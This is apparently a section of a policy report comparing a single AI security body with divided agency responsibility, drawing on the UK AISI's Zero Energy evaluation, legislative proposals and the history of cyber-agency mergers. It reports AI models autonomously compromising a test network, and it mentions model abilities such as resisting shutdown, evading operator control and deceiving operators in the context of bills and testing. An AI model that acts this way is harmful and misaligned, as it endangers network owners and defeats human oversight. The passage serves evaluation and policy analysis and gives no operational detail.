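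Zero Energy was supposed to stay difficult for longer than it did. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. The model therefore had to find a way through that the builders had not intended.

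Both Astra models did so in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays the institute's account that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and some headlines used those figures. Its typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

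Several conditions limit what the result means for a real company:

- The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended.

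The setup error is the most important of these for interpreting the result. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside the company. The test therefore shows that the Astra models can take over a fairly well-secured network from within, but not that they can break in from the internet. That is still serious, because real attackers often get a foothold with a stolen password or a deceptive email. The error also doesn't easily explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, assuming all three started with the same extra access. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

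The result also doesn't show which company's models are best at hacking, because the institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. The institute can't say exactly how much harder the range is than The Last Ones, but it regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that solves every run might be capable of more.

Once a model solves a range every time, that range cannot measure whether the next model is better. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in model use, while the range took five months to build. The institute is therefore more likely to run short of people who can build hard tests than of money to run them.

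### What happened after the test

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in its own risk framework. One criterion for that level is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The UK AISI said its results supported the rating. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted fuller access, according to Thesis9.

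OpenAI made each of those decisions itself. The institute could confirm that the model was dangerous without safeguards, but it could not have delayed the release or set conditions for it. It published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. It may well have warned ministers and security officials privately before then, but a hospital's IT manager would have learned the result only after customers were using the model.

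### What the NCSC does

The UK AISI's April evaluation refers readers who want advice to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. The NCSC runs Cyber Essentials, which helps organisations put basic protections in place. It published a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing fewer systems to the internet and fixing flaws within hours.

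The NCSC also takes reports of incidents and helps with serious ones, which gives it evidence that a laboratory test can't provide. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were running security-testing software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

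That warning and the Zero Energy report came a week apart. The NCSC described criminals exploiting old flaws with ordinary tools, while the report described the Astra models doing original research in a laboratory. Both accounts can be right, since the institute measures what the best models can do and the NCSC sees what attackers use. An organisation that followed only the institute's work might worry about exotic attacks before it had installed its software updates, while one that looked only at incidents would have little warning of what attackers might do once cheaper models catch up.

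The NCSC is also partly responsible for anticipating future threats. Its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers current threats and predicts how they will develop up to 2028.

### What regulators and ministers do

Regulators enforce the law on organisations that use AI. If an AI agent at a British hospital leaked patient records, as in the Australian example, the hospital would have to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. It could ask the NCSC for help if the leak involved an attack. It would have no duty to tell the UK AISI, although the institute might be best able to work out why the agent leaked the records.

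Standards also come from outside the institute. In 2025 DSIT published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which it hoped to turn into a global standard, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament.

Ministers decide what to do about a test result. On 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber threats that drew on the institute's findings. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, published a separate letter in the Financial Times that day (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026), but neither letter required companies to do anything.

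### How the two bodies work together

The UK AISI has depended on the NCSC for security expertise since well before Zero Energy. When Kyle renamed the institute, he told Parliament that it would build on the NCSC's work as the national technical authority for cyber security. His statement, published in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), also mentions the government's defence laboratory and the Home Office as partners. The institute built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy's design. A realistic range requires both the institute's knowledge of how to test a language model and the NCSC's knowledge of how a careful company protects its network.

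They also publish together. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post on how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate part of the response. There is less public evidence that they share staff. Beaumont brought GCHQ experience to the institute's leadership, but one appointment doesn't show that people regularly move between the two.

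The July 2026 reorganisation could make this cooperation harder. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, while the NCSC reports to the foreign secretary through GCHQ. Cyber security policy went to another department. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that "it doesn't feature in the name or the primary remit" there, and questioned whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated. The Institute for Government, a think tank, similarly objected to abolishing DSIT, which had brought related subjects together.

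So far the cooperation seems to have survived. The institute started Zero Energy after April and finished it by November, so the work continued through the reorganisation, and the two bodies published their findings and advice on the same day. A sudden attack on hospitals would be a harder test, because the two bodies could not choose the timing, and officials under different ministers would have to agree within hours on what to tell the public.

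### One task out of six

| Task | Who mainly does it in the UK | The UK AISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | NCSC and the rest of GCHQ | Reports what new models could let attackers do |
| Standards and guidance | NCSC and government departments | Contributes research |
| Model testing | UK AISI | Leads |
| Defence of government and critical systems | Owners of the systems, with help from the NCSC | Studies how AI could help defenders |
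| Incident response | NCSC, with the police if there is a crime | No regular role |
| Enforcement | Regulators for each sector | None |

The UK has given model testing to one institute, but no single body is responsible for AI security as a whole. The institute has no legal duty to test any particular model, and it cannot test one before release if the developer refuses. The United States also gave civilian model testing to one centre, so the UK's division of work is more like the American one than the institute's reputation suggests. The British institute is stronger than the American centre mainly because it has more staff, works closely with the NCSC and can publish what it finds.

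## The case for a single dedicated AI security body

People who call for a single AI security body mean at least three different things, and an argument for one is often a weak argument for the others. The widest version is a full agency that would take over all six tasks, from gathering intelligence on attackers to punishing companies. A technical authority would only test models and give advice. A regulator could license models or stop their release, and might rely on someone else's tests.

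### CISA as lead agency for the AI sector

The American proposal closest to a full agency would expand CISA's role. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called on the government to declare the AI industry critical infrastructure and to make CISA responsible for its cyber security. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that the new sector, which would join 16 existing ones, would include chips, data centres, model weights and the systems companies use to evaluate their models. Companies in the sector could get federal help, often free, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to their business.

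CISA would then lead on threat intelligence, defence and incident response for AI companies. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA suits the job because of its legal mission and its experience with eight other sectors and with problems that cross industries. She and her co-author argue that so many services now depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread through several sectors. The designation alone would not let CISA test a model before release or stop one. It would also give new duties to an agency that had recently lost many of its staff.

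Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day. But he predicts that any attempt to name one federal lead for AI security would start a turf war.

### A technical authority for testing and advice

In Australia, campaigners mostly wanted a technical authority. In September 2025, The Strategist called for an "AI security and safety institute" that could test models without relying on other countries, speed up safety research and give Australia a say internationally. It proposed that legal powers come from a wider critical infrastructure law and new duties for developers. Two weeks earlier, Good Ancestors' submission to Home Affairs on the national cyber security strategy had made three separate recommendations: a safety institute, an AI Act and a specialised response to AI incidents. Australia now has the institute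 and plans a regulator, so the government has largely followed the campaigners in keeping testing and enforcement separate.

The main American bill for a technical authority comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) presents the bill as a way to make companies more transparent.

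The bill makes testing compulsory, but it does not require a model to pass. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test, because the bill bans release only by developers that withhold cooperation or information. The Energy Department would therefore be a technical authority with guaranteed access, which the UK AISI lacks, but it could not license models.

A second weakness is the threshold, which measures how much computing went into a model rather than what the model can do. A smaller model that was unusually good at hacking would not be covered. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

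The two senators also put off deciding on a permanent body. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent arrangement within 360 days of the bill becoming law, which could be a new agency or a new office in an existing one. Waiting makes sense if nobody yet knows which tests work, but it would delay a decision on who can stop a dangerous release.

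Hawley supported the voluntary scheme that President Trump signed in June 2026 but said he "would go farther" and make the reporting and monitoring compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). ARI's president also wanted Congress to make the order's protections mandatory.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for the AI industry, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the brokerage industry, that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models to the new standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The body would start as a technical authority and become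 something close to a regulator.

Officials were already considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the plan followed complaints from AI companies about the government's improvised moves against new models in June. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal. The industry would help to set the standards, which may help to explain their support. The accord that Trump and six developers signed in September instead led to each company hiring its own auditors.

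### A regulator that can refuse permission

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the strongest regulator. When they announced their plans on 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, described a pause in advanced AI development until "a federal regulator" had written safety rules. The bill they unveiled on 23 September would make that regulator a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

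Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier models throughout their lives. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any system that counted as superintelligent. An expert advisory board would support the agency. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

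Despite its rank, the department would handle only part of AI security. Its sponsors assign it testing and enforcement but do not mention helping a hospital under attack or sharing intelligence about foreign spies. CISA and the NSA would presumably keep that work.

The ban attached to the department is much harder to defend than the department. It would forbid anyone to develop, own, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors credit today's models with that ability in their press release. The ban would therefore cover models that companies already use. Congress could create a licensing department without the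 ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" on AI that designs better AI, which he hoped might win some Republican votes.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours a milder regulator. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he outlines a commission of about five members that could demand reports from AI companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should also license models. Emergency orders could be less drastic than the export control of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complained about the lack of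 such a middle course.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest licensing scheme. Before a large training run, companies would first notify the government, then submit a risk assessment and eventually need approval to start. After training, regulators could block deployment until independent tests showed that the model was acceptably safe. The government could enforce the scheme by preventing companies that refused oversight from acquiring enough advanced chips for their next training run. Belfield assumes that the strongest models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing, so the scheme would need to cover only five to ten companies. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if that changed.

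| Proposal | Main tasks | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CISA as lead agency | Threat intelligence, defence, incident response | None from the designation itself |
| Hawley–Blumenthal programme | Model testing | Only against a developer that does not cooperate |
| FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | Model testing, standards | None at first, later a condition of sale |
| Sunstein's commission | Rules, investigation, penalties | Emergency orders and perhaps licences |
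| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Monitoring, rules, enforcement | Approval before deployment |

No proposal in the table covers all six tasks.

### Four arguments for unification

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce experts | Very few people can test a frontier model properly. A team that is too small can't do the work at all. | Put the experts in one place. |
| One place to report | A developer that finds a theft or a dangerous ability must tell the government quickly. Choosing between offices takes time and may end with the wrong one. | Give developers one contact. |
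| No natural owner | One model can create cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Existing agencies each know only one field. | Make one body responsible for the model. |
| Blame | Officials take more care when they will have to answer for a failure. Agencies that share a duty can blame each other. | Give the duty to one body. |

One argument for a single body is that experts are scarce, and there is good evidence for it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource for any new body, and that companies employ more and more of them. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. If a government could recruit 60 such people and gave ten to each of six agencies, each agency might have too few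 to build something like Zero Energy, the UK AISI's hardest test network.

But this supports only a technical authority. Prosecutors, hospital inspectors and incident responders have different skills from testers, so moving them into the same organisation would not reduce the number of testers needed. Even a well-staffed testing body has to get knowledge of real networks from elsewhere, as the UK AISI did from the NCSC.

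AI developers also need a single place to report security problems. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare statistics website arrived in a generic inbox, and an American developer had to choose between several offices in the summer of 2026. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted dedicated, trusted systems for sharing incident reports between AI companies, other industries and government. A government could provide one without merging agencies by opening a single reporting desk, staffed day and night and required to pass each report to the right agency. This would be a much smaller change than any of the three proposals, though the desk would need enough authority to make the receiving agency take the case.

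The argument about natural owners depends on how dangerous abilities occur together. The same model may be able to plan a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon and evade its operators' control, and one way past its safeguards may expose all of these abilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill groups such risks together in its list of "adverse AI incidents", which covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a model to deceive its operators. A tester with access to the model can check for all four, while a health or cyber security agency would probably check only for the risks in its own field.

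This again supports a technical authority, and a regulator for cases where the only remedy is to change or withhold the model. It is a weaker reason for a full agency, because the consequences still fall in separate fields. The country would need its public health service if somebody used a model to make a pathogen, and people who understand ports if somebody used one to shut down a port.

The argument does not rule out cooperation between agencies either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says the United States has "no referee, no rulebook, no accountability" for AI, but it proposes a shared scale of hazard levels. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together, so developers would face one set of rules. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check that they followed it.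 It is doubtful that the agencies could agree within the proposed six months, given how long NIST took to write a draft guide.

Of the four arguments, only the one from blame supports a regulator or a full agency more than a technical authority. It would be unfair to blame the UK AISI for the release of a dangerous model, since it could not have stopped the release, but a body with that power could fairly be blamed. However, a regulator that expects blame will tend to refuse too often, because the public sees the harm from a model it wrongly approved but rarely notices the benefits of one it wrongly held back. Australia or the United States could also get much of the benefit of clear blame by assigning each task to one named agency.

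### What happened when governments merged cyber agencies

A single AI security body would follow a precedent in cyber security, where Britain, Singapore and Australia each gathered scattered teams into one national body between 2015 and 2018.

| Merged body | What went in | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2016 | GCHQ's information security arm, the national computer emergency team, a cyber assessment centre, and the cyber work of the office that advised on protecting infrastructure | Police, privacy and sector regulators, responsibility for ministries' own security |
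| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2015 | The home affairs ministry's technology security authority and some work of one of IMDA's predecessors | Police, armed forces, financial and privacy regulators |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre as part of ASD, 2018 | A joint centre that several agencies had staffed since 2014, and the national computer emergency team | Home Affairs' security rules, police, privacy regulator |

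The British merger was meant to bring together work that was spread across many bodies. George Osborne, the chancellor, had complained in 2015 of an "alphabet soup" of agencies. In 2016 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the British government for Parliament, counted at least 12 teams or organisations at the centre of government that helped protect information, many of which issued guidance.

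The NCSC did well at work that a central team can do for everybody. The NAO reported in 2019 that an NCSC tool had helped block 54.5 million fake emails in a year, and that Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. These figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the merger. Britain had also launched a five-year cyber security strategy worth £1.9 billion, and some of the same engineers might have built the tool under the old arrangement.

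The WannaCry attack of May 2017 tested the new arrangement seven months after the NCSC opened. The malicious program locked computers around the world and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, the organisations that run its public hospitals and related services. Officials had inspected cyber security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The NAO found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the health service's response, because the service had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack. Britain had a single national cyber security centre, but the hospitals belonged to a different part of government with its own chain of command.

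Ministries' old systems remained a problem long after the merger. In January 2025 the NAO reported that independent reviewers had found significant gaps in the security of 58 critical government IT systems, and that ministries were running at least 228 outdated ones. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. The NCSC could advise ministries on these problems, but it did not own their computers or set their budgets.

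Singapore's Cyber Security Agency was three years old when attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, the country's largest group of public health institutions, in mid-2018. They also took records of the medicines given to about 160,000 of those patients. Database administrators noticed and stopped unusual queries on 4 July, but nobody told the agency until 10 July, even though the merger had given companies and hospitals one place to report to. The agency's powers under the Cybersecurity Act did not take effect until the end of August 2018. A committee of inquiry concluded in January 2019 that the attackers' success had not been inevitable and that some staff at the health system's IT provider had failed to act effectively or in time.

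Australia's first attempt at unification, in 2014, brought people from the police, the intelligence services and the attorney-general's department into one centre, but they still belonged to their own organisations. The government moved the centre into ASD in July 2018, as a review of the intelligence agencies had recommended. According to ASD, the share of government bodies that had reached the second maturity level on all of the Essential Eight controls fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. ASD had made the controls stricter between the two years, so the fall does not mean that security got worse, but a large majority of government bodies were still below that level six years after the merger.

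Australia also found that it needed someone outside ASD to coordinate the agencies. It created the post of National Cyber Security Coordinator after data thefts from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022 affected millions of people.

The three cases make a stronger case for a technical authority than for a full agency. Each merger gave the country a stronger source of advice and a better-known contact. None brought in the police or the main privacy and financial regulators, and none made the owners of weak systems repair them. An AI testing body could probably repeat the NCSC's success by testing a model once on behalf of every ministry and bank, but it would have as much trouble as the NCSC in getting a hospital to replace an old server.

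### Protecting a single body from its own government

The main objection to all three proposals is that one body is a single point of failure. If a government cuts its budget, replaces its head or tells it to keep quiet, no other agency has the staff to do the work. NIST's testing centre lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its evaluations of models, which shows how quickly this can happen. A full agency would carry the greatest risk, because a weak leader or budget cut would affect hospital warnings and incident response as well as testing.

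Two other dangers come from outside the government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. AI companies might also capture the body, especially if they funded it. The article compares industry funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public members than industry members on its board, but critics worry that the public members' own interests can change over time.

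Supporters of a single body reply that a legislature can protect it through statute, fixed funding and public reporting. This is reasonable, though each safeguard has limits.

A statute can create duties that a minister may not quietly drop. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, would require the energy secretary to run the tests and send Congress an updated plan every year. Protecting the people in charge from dismissal is harder for an American statute. Sunstein would like his commission to be independent, but he thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional authority to make it so, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the central bank and possibly a few others. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without good cause, though no court could enforce that promise. The British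 and Australian parliaments don't face this obstacle, but the UK AISI is still part of a ministry and has no statute to protect it.

Fixed funding matters because governments move money when priorities change. The NAO found that the British government had lent or transferred more than a third of the money planned for the first two years of its 2016 cyber security programme to other national security work, such as counter-terrorism. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not provide any money. A levy on AI companies would be harder for ministers to divert, but the body would then be paid by the companies it assesses, as credit-rating agencies are. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a compromise in which companies pay only for shared testing equipment, while neutral sources fund the people who decide what "safe" means. It also recommends that different organisations write the standards,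 maintain the equipment and carry out the evaluations. Under this arrangement, a country could still have one technical authority for testing, but not one body for everything.

Public reporting is probably the most useful protection, because outsiders can see when it stops. It is also the hardest to reconcile with secrecy, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. A law could require a short public summary of every test by a fixed date, without the dangerous details, and a notice to the legislature whenever a minister asks for a delay. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires neither. Its tests would be classified, the developer would receive the formal report, and Congress would get a general plan that draws on the results.

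## The case for divided responsibility, with or without a coordinator

A government that leaves AI security with its existing agencies needs such safeguards less, because one budget cut or bad appointment can't stop all the work. Divided responsibility is also common, so anyone who wants a single body for AI has to explain why AI is different. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on cooperation between American agencies, cites an estimate that the average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe the same pattern in food safety, finance and border security.

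### Agencies already have the powers and the knowledge

In its National AI Plan, the Australian government made the simplest argument for dividing responsibility. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls agencies and regulators "best placed to assess AI uses and harms in their specific sectors". Much of the law they need already exists. A Treasury review found, for example, that Australian consumers have the same protections when they buy an AI product as when they buy any other.

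Suppose the AI in a hospital's drug pump sets the wrong dose. The fault might lie in the model, the sensor that feeds it or the way nurses enter a patient's weight. A medical device regulator can investigate all three and may be able to order a recall. A new AI agency would know more about the model, but it would have to hire people who understand pumps or ask the regulator for help.

A merger could also replace one boundary between agencies with another. AI is becoming part of ordinary systems, so it is hard to say where an AI agency's work would end. A criminal might log in to a hospital's network with a stolen password, use one AI tool to write malicious code and then reach patient records through the hospital's own AI agent. If an AI agency handled only "AI incidents", someone would first have to decide whether this was one. If it handled every incident involving AI, it would soon be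 doing most of the cyber security agency's job.

Some governments separate agencies on purpose, so that one can check another. Freeman and Rossi give the example of workplace safety in the United States, where one agency writes and enforces the rules and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. They also say that having several agencies share a field may insure against any one agency's failure, improve expertise and create useful competition. Some scholars add that companies find it harder to capture several agencies than one.

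These arguments are strong for the uses of AI but weaker for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to use. American financial regulation shows the danger of dividing responsibility. Five federal agencies split the work by type of business. Critics cited by Freeman and Rossi say this left some firms without a regulator and did not deal with the risks of new conglomerates. Congress responded in 2010 by creating a council to watch for risks to the whole system, but did not substantially reduce the number of regulators.

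Division can also work badly inside a sector. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in American food safety, and in 2008 GAO found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources". In November 2026 GAO reported that several experts it consulted saw similar problems in AI, naming fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges for people who use AI to defend networks. One option it listed for policymakers was to harmonise security requirements, which would not require merging agencies.

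### Landau's defence of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of having several agencies do the same work. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a problem with its rudder. The pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau called the airliner "a very redundant system" and thought that governments could gain reliability in the same way.

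Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that engineers could build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding enough spares. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes his conclusion that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

Suppose an agency misses one dangerous model in five. If a second agency tests the same models, misses the same share, and makes mistakes that are independent of the first agency's, both will miss 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2). With a third such agency, all three will miss 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), 25 times fewer than one agency would miss alone.

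Duplication also helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. If one laboratory says a model can't break into a hardened network, nobody can easily tell whether the model is weak or the test is. If a second laboratory gets the opposite result, both have a reason to recheck their results.

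But this theory supports agencies whose tasks overlap, not agencies that each have their own task. When one agency tests a model, another warns hospitals and a third repairs the damage, all three have to succeed. If each does so four times in five, the whole process works only 51% of the time. Most of the arrangements in the United States, Australia and Singapore are closer to this than to overlapping agencies. Supporters of division can't use Landau's argument to defend them unless at least two bodies can do the same job.

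Some AI testing does have a backup. The United States has both classified and unclassified tests, and the UK AISI's published results on American models gave American hospitals some information their own government was withholding.

### Sagan's reply

Landau's airliner is a good example of redundancy, but a later accident shows how redundancy can fail. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, and experts thought it practically impossible for all three to fail. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the three systems passed close enough together that the fragments disabled them all.

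The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this problem to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many officials wanted more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a plant less safe. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out his three reasons:

- One fault can defeat every part at once. An extra guard, for instance, might be working for the attackers.
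- People may make less effort when they expect somebody else to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- People who feel protected may take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

Having several agencies test an AI model could add little security, or even reduce it. The agencies might all test the same incomplete version because the developer gave them nothing else. An agency short of staff might skip a difficult test because it assumed another agency had run it. A company might release a riskier model because three agencies had looked at it. Each agency that receives the model's weights also gives spies another place to steal them from.

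Landau's calculation changes a great deal if the agencies share some blind spots. Suppose each agency still misses 20% of dangerous models, but 5% of dangerous models are of a kind that none of them can recognise, perhaps because all use the same benchmark. Each agency then misses about 15.8% of the remaining 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a dangerous model is 5% plus 0.95 × 0.158³, or about 5.4%.

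| Assumption | Each agency misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5% of dangerous models fool every agency | 20% | 5.4% |
| 5% fool every agency, and each also takes less care | 30% | 6.7% |
| 10% fool every agency | 20% | 10.1% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that shared failures can matter more than shirking. A fourth agency would reduce the 5.4% only to about 5.1%, whereas a different kind of test might catch some of the models that every agency misses. A government that wants its agencies to back each other up should therefore give them different methods and sources of information. This is harder in the United States, where one president can tell every agency to withhold a result.

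Shirking would have to be severe to make three agencies worse than one. If 5% of dangerous models would get past any agency, each of the three would have to miss about 56% of dangerous models before they did worse together than a single agency that missed 20%. Still, *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, shows that in theory a system with more backup can become less reliable when its members rely on each other's efforts.

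How likely this is depends on how much each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness, as the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He examined an example in which Sagan assumed that one guard was 75% effective and that each extra guard took 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness. Under those assumptions, the force as a whole does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, the force gets close to 100% and stays there as many more guards are added.

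Nobody had published data on which assumption was right. Bunn added that a larger force could make an insider less dangerous, because it would have enough people to require two guards for critical jobs. Ghaffarzadegan later built a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas. In it, shared failures made security fall as the number of guards grew, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did no harm. Ghaffarzadegan built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how large they are in practice.

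Bunn advised running exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Governments could do something similar with AI by sending models with known dangerous abilities to several agencies and counting how often the agencies miss the same ability. A low count would support having separate testing teams, while a high one would suggest that the government is paying several times for much the same answer.

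A merged agency would have the staff and equipment of all three, so it should miss less than any one of them alone. In the example with shared blind spots, it would match the three separate agencies if pooling the experts cut the miss rate from 20% to about 5%. If the failures were independent, it would have to cut the rate to 0.8% to match them. The value of duplication therefore depends on how independent the agencies are and how much better the experts would be together.

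Duplication also produces more false alarms. If each of three agencies independently objects to one harmless model in ten, about 27% of harmless models will draw at least one objection. That is tolerable if an objection only leads to another test, but a much bigger problem if each agency can block a release. Freeman and Rossi consider arrangements that require every agency's agreement especially troublesome, because each agency gets a veto. Duplication is therefore better suited to testing and warnings than to enforcement.

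### When intelligence agencies should merge

After the attacks of 2001, the United States had to choose between overlapping and unified intelligence agencies, knowing that missing a threat can be disastrous. The official commission on the attacks blamed poor information sharing, including between the FBI and the CIA. In 2004, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to bring the agencies closer together.

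Freeman and Rossi report that the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, who studied these changes, warned in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006) that unification could destroy "needed safeguards" and remove useful competition among agencies and among the congressional committees that oversee them. In a later chapter, she also noted that redundancy might encourage agencies to leave work to others, and that it was unclear how much the reforms would improve intelligence.

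Her concerns suggest, as a rough rule, that merging agencies helps most when each has part of the evidence and they don't put it together, as happened before the 2001 attacks. Separate agencies are most useful when one of them might misread the evidence. In 2002, for example, most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's small intelligence office disagreed and was right, and Energy Department specialists doubted an important piece of the evidence. A single agency might never have recorded the dissent, although recording it did not stop the war.

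AI security has both kinds of problem. A second generic inbox would not have helped Australia with OpenAI's warning, but a second team should check any judgement that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A government could therefore unify incident reporting while keeping more than one group of testers.

### What the Homeland Security merger cost

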